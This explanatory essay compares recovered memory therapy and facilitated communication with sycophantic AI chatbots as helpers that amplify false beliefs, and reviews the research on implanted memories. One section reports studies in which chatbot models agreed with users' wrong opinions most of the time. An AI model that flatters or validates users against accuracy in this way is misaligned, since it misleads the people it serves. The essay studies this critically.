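# Recovered Memory Therapy, Facilitated Communication and Sycophantic AI: How Helpers Amplify False Beliefs

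## What were these two practices, and what is belief amplification?

Recovered memory therapy was a kind of psychotherapy that tried to find hidden memories of childhood abuse. It was at its height in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s. Therapists obtained detailed accounts of abuse that their clients had not known about. In facilitated communication (FC), an assistant called the facilitator supports the hand, arm or body of a disabled person who points at letters or types. This produced fluent sentences from people whose teachers had thought them unable to read.

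People went to recovered memory therapists to find out what had happened to them as children, and parents went to facilitators to find out what their child would say if he could speak. Fraud played little part in either practice. The helpers often supplied the answers themselves without knowing it, and sincerely believed they had discovered them.

Child abuse is common, and many reports of it are true, including some from people who had not thought about the abuse for years. Wright, Ost and French write in *Recovered and false memories* (The Psychologist, 2006) that children often do not disclose abuse unless someone asks. Many non-speaking people communicate by sign, picture board or speech device without a facilitator. The history of the two practices does not contradict these facts.

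### Recovered memory therapy

The idea is much older than the therapy. In *The Aetiology of Hysteria* (1896), Sigmund Freud traced every case of hysteria, then a diagnosis for a wide range of nervous and bodily symptoms, to sexual experiences in early childhood. He reported finding them in all eighteen of his cases, six men and twelve women. He wrote that before treatment patients "know nothing about these scenes", and that they were usually indignant when he warned them that such scenes would emerge. If a patient produced a memory that did not explain the symptom well enough, Freud told the patient that an earlier, more significant one must lie behind it, and he kept searching.

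Freud saw the obvious objection that the doctor plants the scenes by suggestion. Suggestion means influencing what a person believes or remembers through questions, hints, expectations or feedback. Freud thought the objection untenable. He wrote that he had never yet managed to force an expected scene on a patient so that the patient seemed to relive it with all the right feelings. This assurance is odd, because he had just described telling patients what they would find. He also pointed to how alike the scenes were from one patient to the next, and to how neatly each one completed the case history, like the last piece of a picture puzzle. But we would expect the same likeness and neat fit if one doctor with one theory had led all eighteen patients to their scenes.

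Outside confirmation could have shown which of the two explanations was right. Freud called it the one "really unassailable" proof, and he counted two cases in which he had it. In one, a patient's brother confirmed sexual contact in later childhood, though not the earliest scenes. The other rested on two women who had both been Freud's patients.

Freud gave up the theory the next year. "I no longer believe in my neurotica", he told his friend Wilhelm Fliess in a letter of September 1897, which Tidsaand's *Sigmund Freud gjor helomvending i sin teori og nevrosenes opprinnelse* reprints in English. He came to regard some of the scenes as fantasies, and later therapists could use this new theory to dismiss patients who really had been abused.

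The notion of repression survived, holding that the mind can shut a painful memory out of awareness without the person's knowledge, that the hidden memory goes on causing symptoms, and that bringing it back relieves them. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* (Radcliffe and Patihis, 2025) describes how the notion flourished in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s. Therapists of varying professional backgrounds used hypnosis, guided imagery and similar techniques to look for memories of trauma in clients who recalled none.

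Self-help books took the idea to people who had no therapist. The best known was *The Courage to Heal* by Ellen Bass and Laura Davis, first published in 1988. *The Life and Death and Life of Repressed Memories* (Tavris and McNally, 2026) quotes their advice to readers who could recall no specific instance of abuse but had a feeling that something abusive had happened: "it probably did".

Wright, Ost and French recall that by 1995 hundreds of people were recovering memories of childhood sexual abuse. Many confronted the person they remembered as the abuser, and some cases ended in criminal convictions. Memory researchers objected that the therapy might be producing false memories, in which people remember events that did not happen. Participants and onlookers came to call the dispute the "memory wars". *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* (2025) traces much of it to legal cases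 in which patients recovered memories in therapy and then accused relatives, sometimes falsely. The American Psychiatric Association and the American Psychological Association warned their members about unintentionally implanting false memories.

Part of that dispute continues. Brewin (2020), in *Tilting at Windmills*, argues that critics of repression are attacking a view without real defenders, since he could find no influential source that defends unconscious repression. *Belief in Unconscious Repressed Memory Persists* (2021) replies that many clinicians and lawyers do believe in it and that the scientific support is weak or nonexistent. The two sides disagree much less about what therapists should do than their tone suggests. Brewin describes a consensus that recovered memories may be true, false or a mixture, and that suggestive techniques are hazardous with patients who remember no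 abuse.

### Facilitated communication

Rosemary Crossley developed FC in the 1970s while working at the St Nicholas Institution in Melbourne. *Facilitated Communication and Children with Disabilities* (Simpson and Myles, 1995) recounts her work there with Anne McDonald, a young woman with a form of cerebral palsy who could not walk or feed herself. The staff believed that McDonald had a profound intellectual disability, but Crossley did not. When she supported McDonald's index finger, McDonald seemed able to point to objects and later to spell. In 1979, at eighteen, McDonald left to live with Crossley, and the two were later instrumental in closing the institution over its treatment of residents.

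According to McGill University's history of the technique, Crossley used it with twelve children, and both the hospital and the state health commission disputed her findings from the start. She carried on at a new centre, DEAL, which opened in 1986 to help people with severe communication disorders.

Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education at Syracuse University, saw FC in Australia in 1988 or 1989 (accounts differ) and brought it to the United States, where it spread very quickly. Viadero's *Keyboard Helps Autistic Youths Find Their Voices, Advocates Say* (1992) reported that Biklen and his staff had trained more than 1,500 facilitators in two years. *Prisoners of Silence*, a 1993 Frontline television documentary quoted in NZ Skeptics' *Has FC Changed since the early 1990s?* (2025), reported that 38 states had FC networks by then and that millions of dollars of public money were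 paying for facilitators in schools and adult centres.

Viadero's article also describes a facilitator, Julie Hunt, a speech therapist at a residential school for severely disabled children. Hunt went to her first FC workshop in 1990 as a sceptic. She kept her students on pictures for a long time at first because, she said, "I had to convince myself". She was won over when she began to feel the students pressing towards the letters, and she told Viadero that after that she saw no reason to steer their hands. Bernard, a seventeen-year-old pupil who had three hand signs and a measured IQ below 25, went on to type whole sentences with her finger under his wrist.

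Hunt had better evidence than a feeling in her fingertip. Bernard once typed that he had been swimming over the weekend. He indicated that it had not been at the town pool, so she asked whether he had used the kiddie pool or got a new one, and he typed "new one". She did not believe it, but later learned that staff at his group home had let the residents splash about in a hot tub. A message containing a fact the facilitator doesn't know is the right kind of evidence to look for. This exchange is suggestive but falls well short of a test, because Hunt's question had supplied the words "new one", and she took them to mean the hot tub only after she had heard about it.

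Biklen declined to run experiments on the people he studied, saying that a test might damage their confidence. Critics compared FC to a Ouija board. The psychologist James Mulick told Viadero that his own board had impressed him as a child until he noticed it "misspelling the same words I did". The question of who was writing had some urgency by then, because children were making allegations of sexual and physical abuse through their facilitators. Simpson and Myles reviewed the controlled studies in 1995 and concluded that people using FC answered correctly only to the extent that their facilitators had the information needed.

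### When a helper's agreement is evidence

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to people's messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots now use a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate.

Accuracy is central to that definition. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives the popular definition as a tendency to favor responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. A chatbot that agrees with a user who correctly states the boiling point of water is not being sycophantic. SycoDrift, a test described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), therefore includes ratings of each user claim's validity, stakes and openness, so that a grader can distinguish appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed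 correction.

Sycophantic chatbots differ from the older cases in where the belief starts. Therapists and facilitators brought their own expectations and got them back from the client, whereas a chatbot's user brings the belief and the program returns it with approval. The comparison depends on how much the user should learn from the reply, not on whether the chatbot believes anything.

Suppose someone shows a business plan to a friend, and the friend calls it sound. Whether that is good news depends on what the friend would have said about a bad plan. Agreement is evidence only if the helper would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In the form given in *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form*, it reads:

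posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the helper replies, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the reply is if the claim is true than if it is false.

If a helper agrees with 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, agreement should multiply the odds that a claim is true by 90 ÷ 30, or 3. Someone who starts at 50% confidence has odds of 1 to 1, which rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. Someone who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. A single agreement, even from a discriminating helper, should therefore not make a very unlikely claim look likely.

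A second helper agrees 95% of the time whether the claim is true or false. The ratio is 1, so this helper's agreement should not change anyone's odds that the claim is true. It may still feel like more support than the first helper's agreement, because the second helper agrees more often.

The same arithmetic applies to disagreement. The 90/30 helper disagrees with 10% of true claims and 70% of false ones, so a "no" has a ratio of one seventh and lowers 50% confidence to 12.5%. If a "yes" raises the odds, a "no" has to lower them. *The Courage to Heal* broke this rule by counting a memory of abuse as evidence for abuse without counting the lack of one as evidence against it. Freud broke it too, or very nearly, since it is hard to think of a reaction he would have taken as a sign that he was wrong. When his patients protested that they had no feeling of remembering the scenes, their disbelief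 seemed to him to provide "conclusive proof" that the scenes were real.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who gave seven families of chatbot models simple statements of opinion such as "I believe the answer is X". When the opinion was wrong, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with family averages from 46.6% to 95.1%. At the overall average, even a model that agreed with every correct opinion would have a ratio of only about 1.6, so its agreement would raise 50% confidence to 61%. At the highest family average, it would raise 50% to only 51%. These are test questions from 2025 and newer models may do better, but the results suggest how weak a chatbot's agreement can be as evidence. Batista and Griffiths also give the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer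 or it's just you, then asking whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to agree with you both times.

Belief amplification is a rise in someone's confidence in a belief that comes from a helper's responses and not from new evidence about whether it is true. If a user goes from 50% to 75% because the 95/95 helper agreed, the whole rise is amplification, whereas the same rise after the 90/30 helper agreed is ordinary learning. The mistake is to treat a reply shaped by one's own belief as independent of it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows with a mathematical model that even an ideally rational user is vulnerable. An amplified belief can still be true. A suggestive therapist makes a client's memory unreliable but not necessarily false, because a client who really was abused can also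 become surer of it for a bad reason.

In practice, nobody sees how the helper would have behaved if the claim had been false. Blinding is a way to find out. It withholds information that could shape a person's answer, so that others can tell where the answer comes from. A wine taster who cannot see the label, for example, has to judge by the wine alone. The Los Angeles Times' *'Prisoners' Puts Autism Technique to Test* (1993) described the stricter, double-blind kind as a test in which neither subject nor observer can distort the evidence. In FC, a tester can show the disabled person a picture that the facilitator has not seen and ask what it was. Recovered memory therapy has no test this clean, because the event, if there was one, happened decades ago and often nobody in the room has an independent record of it. Wright, Ost and French write that much of what people recall cannot be confirmed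 or disconfirmed.

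## How did therapy produce memories of events that never happened?

Many clients went to therapy for reasons other than abuse. Greg Zimmerman, a lawyer in Boulder, Colorado, went because his father had killed himself. He later told ABC television that when he tried to talk about the painful things in his life, his therapist "kept saying that there was something else". Although he had said nothing to prompt it, she eventually told him that he resembled patients of hers who had suffered satanic ritual abuse, meaning torture by secret devil-worshipping cults, which some therapists then believed was widespread.

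Zimmerman's story is one of many that the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus collected in *The Reality of Repressed Memories* (1993) from therapists' books, clients' letters, sworn testimony and a few recordings. Loftus was a prominent critic of the therapy and chose her examples, so they show what some therapists did but not how many did it. Even the therapists' own accounts need some caution, because the anthropologist Sherrill Mulhern found alarming discrepancies between such accounts and tapes of the same sessions. Still, some of the most damaging material comes from therapists who were recommending their methods to others.

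### Symptoms as signs

The process usually began with a diagnosis. Popular books listed low self-esteem, depression, suicidal thoughts and sexual problems as after-effects of abuse. One of these books was by the therapist E. Sue Blume, who advertised herself as the creator of the "Incest Survivors' Aftereffects Checklist". Abuse can cause such problems, but so can many other things. A symptom raises the odds of abuse only to the extent that it is more common among abused people than among others, so matching a list long enough to fit most unhappy people raises the odds only slightly.

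Some therapists also asked whether there were parts of childhood the client could not remember. This is a poor question because struggling to remember can make people think their memory is bad. Wright, Ost and French describe an experiment in which Belli and colleagues (1998) asked some people to recall four childhood events and others to recall twelve, which is harder. The people asked for twelve afterwards rated their childhood memory as worse. A client who has spent an hour straining to remember may well report gaps for the same reason.

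In one case an accused father hired a private investigator to visit his daughter's therapist, posing as a patient with nightmares and trouble sleeping. On the third visit the therapist told the investigator that she was an incest survivor. When the investigator said she remembered no trauma, the therapist replied that this was often so, because the brain had blocked a memory too painful to deal with. The therapist recommended *The Courage to Heal* and read out a list of symptoms from another book, nodding at the ones she thought fitted. *Remembering Dangerously* (Loftus, 1995) also describes an undercover patient from CNN who got the same diagnosis in her first session.

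These visits are about as close as anyone came to a blind test of the diagnosis. Whatever the investigator's own childhood had been like, the therapist made the diagnosis from a made-up complaint alone. But the visits involved only two therapists, and the investigator saw one of them on behalf of a man with an obvious interest in the result.

### A rule that no evidence can count against

Most clients would object at this point that they remembered no such abuse. In *The Courage to Heal*, Bass and Davis told readers that they did not need the sort of recall that would stand up in court, and that knowledge of abuse often starts with "a tiny feeling, an intuition". They wrote that if you think you were abused "and your life shows the symptoms, then you ...". They added that nobody they had talked to had suspected abuse and later found that it hadn't happened: "The progression always goes the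 other way, from suspicion to confirmation."

That last remark is weak evidence, because a reader who followed the advice had almost no way to conclude that she had not been abused. Her lack of memories did not count against abuse, and neither did a lack of outside evidence, because Bass and Davis did not ask for any. Her relatives' denials would carry little weight, since guilty people deny abuse too.

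Loftus is fairer to the book than some of its critics. She points out that it is nearly 500 pages long and that sentences quoted out of context may mislead. She also thinks it was undoubtedly a great comfort to women who had always remembered their abuse. But she worries about readers with no memories of abuse, who could not miss the message that they had probably been abused anyway.

Therapists could apply the same rule to doubt. The writer Betsy Petersen describes this in her memoir *Dancing with Daddy*. She had been in therapy for almost a year, over problems with her children, when she began to fear that her father had done something to her. She tried to work out what might have happened, then told her therapist that she didn't know "if I made it up or if it's real". This doubt was the best warning she had, but the therapist explained it away, saying that the scene felt like a story because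 "when something like that happens, everybody acts like it didn't".

Petersen then set to work with her skill as a reporter and novelist: "I used the memories I had to get to the memories I didn't have." This makes her growing certainty poor evidence against her father, though it doesn't prove that he was innocent.

### Making the images

A client who accepted the diagnosis still had no memories of the supposed events. Therapists had several ways of supplying them, all of which easily produced images whose source was hard to identify.

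The most direct method was to ask clients to make something up. One therapist, Olio (1989), advised colleagues to encourage a client who could not remember to "guess" or "tell a story". She described a woman who had become very anxious at a party near a three-year-old girl and had wanted the girl to keep her dress down. The therapist asked the woman to make up what would happen to the girl next. In tears, the woman told a story of abuse, and she later came to believe that she was the little girl in it.

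Dreams served the same purpose. Loftus cites a woman who dreamed of a girl skating on a frozen river as monsters and snakes came up through the ice. Some days later, she began to remember incest. Someone who talks about incest in therapy might well have frightening dreams, but therapists who believed in repression could interpret such a dream as the memory returning.

Renee Fredrickson, who wrote a popular guide to recovering memories, also recommended writing. She told clients to "jot down suspected memories of abuse" that they would like to explore, along with their own sense of how the abuse had happened. If an image or flash came to mind, the therapist should help the client expand on it until she could "complete the picture of what happened". A fragment therefore counted as a success, and nobody was responsible for checking whether it was a memory.

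Fredrickson also praised hypnosis, which many clients and therapists believed could get past the mind's defences. Loftus reviews research suggesting that hypnosis increases people's confidence in their memories more than it improves the memories' accuracy. Under hypnotic regression, in which the hypnotist tells someone to go back to an earlier age, people have remembered being abducted by aliens.

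Therapy sometimes produced scenes that were plainly not memories, because the patient would have been too young to form lasting memories of them. After more than thirty sessions with a doctor of divinity, Patti Barton said she feared that her father had abused her. The therapist then had her visualise her past. She described an eye operation at seven months and, at fifteen months, an assault by her father, after which she tried in baby talk to tell her mother what he had done. Barton's father denied the abuse. Most people's earliest memories date from the age of three or four, so her visualisations could not show whether it had happened.

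Support groups may have added pressure to remember. Survivors of Incest Anonymous, a self-help organisation, accepted people with no memories of abuse and told them that taking part "helps us to remember what happened to us". A newcomer with only a suspicion to share would listen each week to other members' detailed accounts. Loftus wonders how long a group would keep listening to someone who had no memories to report. Her worry is reasonable, but she has no figures on how many members acquired memories this way, and such groups also supported people whose abuse was never in doubt.

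### From an image to a memory

People can usually tell whether they are remembering something or only imagining it. Psychologists explain mistakes about this in terms of source monitoring, which means judging whether something in one's mind comes from an event one perceived or from a dream, a conversation or one's imagination. People have to work out where a mental image came from, partly from how vivid and detailed it is. In *Reports of Recovered Memories of Abuse in Therapy* (2019), Patihis and Pendergrast explain that the link between a piece of information and its source weakens over time, so people can mistake something they imagined for part of the original event.

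Guided imagery affects the cues people use to tell memories from imagination. A therapist who asks what the room looked like, what the client was wearing and how she felt is helping her produce the kind of detail that real memories have. By the tenth session, the image may also be familiar because she remembers it from the ninth.

Briefly imagining an event can make people more confident that it happened, an effect called imagination inflation. Garry, Manning and colleagues demonstrated it in *Imagination Inflation* (1996). They asked people how likely it was that each of forty childhood events had happened to them. Two weeks later they had them imagine a few of the events, such as running to a window, tripping and breaking the glass with a hand. When people rated the list again, 24% of those who had imagined breaking the window were more confident that it had happened, compared with 12%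 of those who had not. The effect was modest, but people had only imagined a few events, and no one they trusted had told them that they really had broken a window.

The ratings in that experiment measured belief, which is different from memory. I may believe that I had measles at two because my mother told me so, without remembering the illness. Many readers of *The Courage to Heal* must likewise have been convinced that they were abused without remembering any abuse. Someone with a false memory also seems to relive the event. People can also keep remembering an event after they stop believing it happened. Therapy could begin with the belief that abuse had happened and then have the client work on picturing it.

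A helper's reaction can also change what people remember. In *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"* (1998), Wells and Bradfield studied 352 people who had watched a security video of a gunman and then tried to pick him out of a set of photographs. He was not in the set, so all 352 chose the wrong man. The experimenters told some of them that they had identified the suspect, told others that they had picked the wrong man, and gave the rest no feedback. Those who were told they were right later remembered being more certain when they chose and having a better view of the gunman. The effect was just as strong among those who said the comment had not influenced them.

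A client might hear such comments from her therapist every week for a year, whereas a witness in a laboratory hears one from a stranger. Loftus and Herzog (1991) interviewed a small, non-random sample of sixteen clinicians who had treated at least one person with a repressed memory, and thirteen said that they invariably believed their clients. If a therapist believes every client, her belief is not evidence that any particular client's memory is accurate.

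Some people may be more prone to these mistakes than others. Tavris and McNally describe research by McNally's team on people who believed they had been abused but had no memory of it, and on others who had been abused and recalled it after a long time without thinking about it. Both groups had difficulty distinguishing what they had imagined from what they had perceived. The second group's abuse was real, so this difficulty does not show whether a particular memory is false.

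### Beth Rutherford

Beth Rutherford, a 19-year-old nurse's assistant, began sleeping badly in the autumn of 1992 because of stress at work. Her father, an Assemblies of God minister in Missouri, suggested she talk to a counsellor at a local church. The Seattle Times' *Woman Says Memory Of Abuse Implanted; Church Settles* (1996) gives the family's account of what followed.

After three sessions over four months, Rutherford felt less stressed, but she mentioned dreams in which she and her friends were raped and her father was present. According to the family's lawsuit, the counsellor told her that the dreams were a sign of sexual abuse in early childhood. Rutherford went back for at least 64 more sessions without telling her parents. The counsellor taught her to hypnotise herself into a trance. Rutherford came to remember that between the ages of seven and fourteen her father had repeatedly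 raped her, once while her mother watched, and that he had made her pregnant and performed an abortion with a coat hanger.

The church authorities confronted her father with the allegations and forced him to resign in October 1994. He had had a vasectomy when she was four, but he was so outraged that he didn't tell them. A year later, the family's lawyer insisted that Rutherford have a gynaecological examination, which according to the newspaper showed that she was still a virgin. She withdrew her accusations. In November 1996 the family settled with the church and the counsellor for $1 million. The counsellor and her husband, the church's pastor, admitted no wrongdoing.

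The evidence is good, but some of it is stronger than the rest. The World Health Organization now advises that no examination can establish whether a woman has had sex, so the vasectomy is stronger evidence, though it is directly relevant only to the pregnancy. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on what happened in the sessions. Rutherford's withdrawal of her accusations is also some evidence, though families can pressure people to take accusations back. *Patients versus therapists*, an article in Psychiatric Times, reports a study of forty people who had withdrawn such accusations. The researchers found no one whose retraction they considered false, though it is hard to see how they could have been sure.

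Rutherford's dreams came before the counsellor's interpretation, and nobody knows why she had them. According to the lawsuit, the counsellor treated them as a record of real events and then helped her find further memories. Rutherford could not say afterwards where the images had come from. She was sure only that they "did not come from my mind", and she could not remember parts of her sessions at all.

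### How common was it?

For years the only estimates came from surveys of therapists. In the spring of 2017, Patihis and Pendergrast instead surveyed 2,326 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They advertised the survey as being about "Life Experiences" to avoid attracting people with a special interest in repressed memories. They asked the 1,082 adults who had ever been in therapy whether a therapist had discussed the possibility that they had been abused as children and had repressed the memories. They also asked whether, during therapy, they had come to remember childhood abuse they had not remembered before.

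Of those who had been in therapy, 20% said yes to the first question and 11% said yes to the second. After adjusting for sex, race and ethnicity, Patihis and Pendergrast estimated that 4% of American adults, or about nine million people, had recovered memories of abuse in therapy. The rate was highest, at 18%, among people who started therapy between 1990 and 1994, and was still about 9% among those who started between 2015 and 2017.

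Among people whose therapists had discussed repressed memories, 46.5% reported recovering some, compared with 2.3% of those whose therapists had not. Of those who reported recovered memories, 93% still believed them, and 43% had cut off contact with relatives because of them.

Therapists suggesting memories would produce this twentyfold difference, but so would clients recovering memories and then talking about repression with their therapists. Brewin objects that the survey did not establish who raised the subject, or whether they did so before or after the memory appeared. Patihis and Pendergrast agree that the link is only a correlation. They also could not check whether any of the memories were true.

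The wording of the second question may have inflated the figures by counting people who had not acquired a false memory. People more often reported recovering memories of emotional (74%) or physical (51%) abuse than of sexual abuse (42%). Someone who has always remembered her father's rages might learn in therapy to call them abuse, and then answer that she had no previous memory "of such abuse". *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* describes the same kind of reinterpretation in people who had not understood, as children, that they were being sexually abused.

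When Patihis and Pendergrast asked people how their memories had returned, 39% mentioned flashbacks. Only a minority mentioned the notorious techniques of guided imagery (9%), hypnosis (7%) and dream interpretation (2.5%). Patihis and Pendergrast suggest that therapists, books or groups may have led clients to expect flashbacks and to treat them as memories. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

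Not every therapist who raised the subject of abuse was at fault. Goodman, Gonzalves and Wolpe, in a reply summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Clinical Psychological Science*, argue that people who were abused often avoid the subject and need a prompt. They think that never asking about childhood trauma is riskier than possibly creating some false memories. Asking once and accepting the answer is also very different from what the undercover investigator encountered.

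European researchers have found the practice too. Dodier, Patihis and Payoux (2019), in *Reports of Recovered Memories of Childhood Abuse in Therapy in France*, surveyed 1,312 people, of whom 551 had been in therapy. Of these, 33 (6%) had recovered memories in therapy of abuse they had not known about, mostly sexual abuse (79%). The German survey *Recovered memories in psychotherapy* (2024) covered 258 therapists. Most (82%) had at some time assumed that a patient had a trauma he or she could not remember, and 35% had used techniques to recover such memories at least once. Only 10% said they assumed such traumas in most of their patients and usually succeeded in recovering memories when they tried.

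Therapy may not be the usual setting for recovering memories of abuse. Dodier and Patihis (2020) surveyed another 3,346 people in France and found 82 who had recovered memories of childhood abuse they had not previously known about. Nine in ten of them had not been in therapy at the time. Many had talked with friends about child abuse, or had come across it in the media, before or while the memories returned. Those conversations might have reminded them of something real or suggested something false, and the survey data do not show which.

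## What did research show about recovered memories?

Researchers had nothing like the picture test for FC to show whether recovered memories were true, so they used indirect methods. Some planted memories of events that, as far as they could tell, had never happened. Others looked for outside evidence to check people's memories of abuse.

Neither method can settle the matter alone. Researchers could not ethically try to convince people that their parents had molested them, so they planted memories of milder events, and their results may not apply to abuse. The searches for evidence dealt with abuse itself, but a search may find nothing only because nobody else knew about the abuse.

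### Lost in the mall

In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people written accounts of four events from their childhood, all supposedly supplied by an older relative. Three were true. In the fourth, which Loftus and Pickrell had made up, the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five and cried until an elderly woman came to help. After two interviews, six of the 24 seemed to remember the false event fully or in part. Loftus and Pickrell called this an "existence proof" that suggestion could create a memory of a whole event, but said they could not estimate how many people were susceptible.

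The experiment became far more influential than its size would justify. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, count more than 2,000 citations of it. Harvey Weinstein's defence team used the experiment to cast doubt on the memories of the women accusing him. Critics complained that Loftus and Pickrell had not defined a partial memory, and that researchers, not the participants, had decided who remembered what.

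In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 participants, each paired with a parent or other older relative. They published their plan in advance and later released their data. Each relative described some real events, gave details of a typical family shopping trip, and said whether the participant had ever got lost in a shop as a child. Murphy and colleagues dropped 63 pairs, about a third of those that had started, because the relative said yes or said no without much confidence.

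The remaining participants read four stories, the third of which was always false. One participant read about running ahead to the sweets aisle of Dunnes Stores in Charleville, losing sight of Mum and bursting into tears. In the story, an elderly lady helped, and it ended with a bar of chocolate. Participants wrote down what they remembered of each event, or that they remembered nothing. Over the following weeks they had two video interviews of 20 to 30 minutes each with someone who did not know them. The interviewers were friendly but kept pressing for details. If a participant could not remember anything, the interviewer might say, "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you."

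Other members of the team then read the transcripts. They recorded a full memory if the participant substantially remembered the event, and a partial memory if there was any element of remembering, however minor. Speculation alone did not count. 15% of participants had a false memory when they first read the story, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second (8% full and 27% partial).

One participant remembered nothing at the first interview. At the second, the participant described running down some stairs into a shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt, and remarked how weird it was to remember the skirt. The researchers' story mentioned the old woman but not the skirt. This looks like a source-monitoring error, in which the participant mistook an imagined skirt for a remembered one.

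Participants also remembered more of the true events over the weeks, from 75% to 87%. Real and false memories both grew under questioning in this experiment, so a therapist who sees a client remember more from one session to the next could be wrong to take this as a sign that the memories are real.

At the end of the second interview, before revealing the trick, the interviewers asked participants whether they remembered each event. Only 14% said they remembered getting lost. Another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. They had reason to believe it, because they thought the story came from their mother or another close relative, who had been right about the other three events. A therapist who tells a client that she was probably abused has no comparable knowledge, because the therapist was not there.

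The false memories were also fainter than the real ones. Participants whom the coders judged to have a false memory rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for true events, and were much less willing to testify to it in court. When the interviewers revealed that one story was false, 85% of participants correctly picked the mall story. They could have worked this out by choosing their haziest memory, so the result does not show that they had never remembered it. But few of them can have been as sure as Beth Rutherford was when her church confronted her father.

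Murphy and colleagues then showed extracts from the interviews to 1,006 mock jurors without warning them that some of the memories might be false. The jurors thought the speaker remembered the false event in 39% of cases, although speakers had claimed to remember it in only 12% of the extracts. When a speaker claimed a memory, 70% of jurors believed the event had happened, compared with 58% when the speaker reported neither a memory of the event nor a belief that it had happened. Most of the jurors' trust therefore had little to do with how convincing the false memories were, since they had no reason to suspect that anyone had invented the event.

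### The same result with other events

Getting lost is common, so the participants may have been remembering something real. Other experimenters planted memories of much rarer events. Wade and colleagues (2002) pasted childhood photographs of twenty students into a picture of a hot-air balloon ride, and by the third interview ten of them had at least a partial memory of the ride. Hyman and colleagues (1995) told students that as children they had spilled a punch bowl over the bride's parents at a wedding, or caused a similar mishap. None of the 51 students remembered the event at the first interview, but about a quarter did at the third.

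The share of participants who formed false memories ranged from 0% to 65% across experiments, partly because each team defined a false memory differently. In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) applied a single standard to the original transcripts from eight studies, with 423 participants in total. To count as a false memory, a report had to show at least moderate acceptance that the event had happened, some mental imagery, and some detail that the experimenters had not supplied. Anyone who ended by denying that they had a memory did not count, however vivid their description.

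Scoboria and colleagues classified 30.4% of the participants as having false memories. About 22% had strong ones, with at least moderate imagery and detail, and the rest of this group had partial ones. A further 23% accepted to some degree that the event had happened but did not seem to remember it. Another 10% described the event vividly and then said they had no memory of it.

The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when experimenters included personal details, asked participants to imagine the event and did not show them a photograph. Recovered memory therapists knew many personal details about their clients, and many asked them to imagine what had happened. However, the pooled figures come from university students remembering events such as balloon rides and spilled punch, and they exclude four other published studies whose transcripts no longer existed.

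### How many people really remembered?

Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews had argued for some time that such figures were too high. Their review, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (2016), estimated that 47% of participants in experiments that tried to plant memories had some experience of remembering the false event, but that only 15% had anything like a full memory. Nash, Wade and colleagues replied in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* (2016) that the true figure was higher and that even 15% would be a serious problem.

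Andrews and Brewin (2024), in *Lost in the Mall?*, went through the Irish transcripts of the 43 accounts that Murphy's team had counted as false memories. They looked for six core details of the planted story: being about five, being lost for a long time, crying, the particular shopping centre, the older woman and the reunion with the family. On average, participants clearly recalled fewer than two of the six. According to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025), 30% recalled none. Two of the ten people with supposedly full memories did not clearly recall getting lost.

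About half of the 43 also described other experiences that might have been real, such as getting lost somewhere else. In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin quote a participant who did not really remember the planted event but added that "me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence". This person's relative had told the researchers, with some confidence, that it had never happened. Murphy and colleagues had already excluded a third of their volunteers because they might have got lost, so it is not surprising that some relatives of the remaining volunteers had forgotten an incident or never heard of it.

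Andrews and Brewin then removed participants who might have had a real experience, recalled too few of the core details, or did not themselves claim to remember. That left five of the 123 participants, or 4%.

Loftus and four colleagues rejected this figure. Wade, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025), in *Still Lost in the Mall*, argue that people reconstruct memories from available material, so we should expect false memories to contain pieces of real ones. A participant who once got lost on a beach might remember the fear and crying from that day as having happened in Dunnes Stores. Andrews and Brewin would exclude such a person, but many false memories may form this way.

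Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, object to counting details at all. As Drouin and colleagues report their argument, the name of the shopping centre should not count for as much as the fact of getting lost, and some of the six details rarely come up when people talk naturally. None of the people with full memories mentioned being five years old, for instance. Murphy and Greene conclude that there is no absolute rate of false memory, because the rate depends on the method and the definition. The figures from the Irish experiment bear them out:

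| What counts as a false memory | Share of the 123 participants |
|---|---|
| The participant claims to remember the event, or only to believe it happened | 66% |
| Coders find any element of memory | 35% |
| The participant claims to remember the event | 14% |
| Coders find that the participant substantially remembers the event | 8% |
| The participant passes Andrews and Brewin's tests | 4% |

Under the definition that produced the 35%, someone can have a false memory while denying that they remember anything. This must be true of at least 26 of the 43 people in that group, because only 17 participants in the whole experiment claimed to remember the event. Andrews and Brewin are right that a court would have little use for such a witness. But their own definition requires people to reproduce a good part of the researchers' script, and a client in therapy usually had no script. Betsy Petersen,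 the memoirist who used the memories she had to get to the ones she didn't have, would have been building on real material, which could still have produced a false memory.

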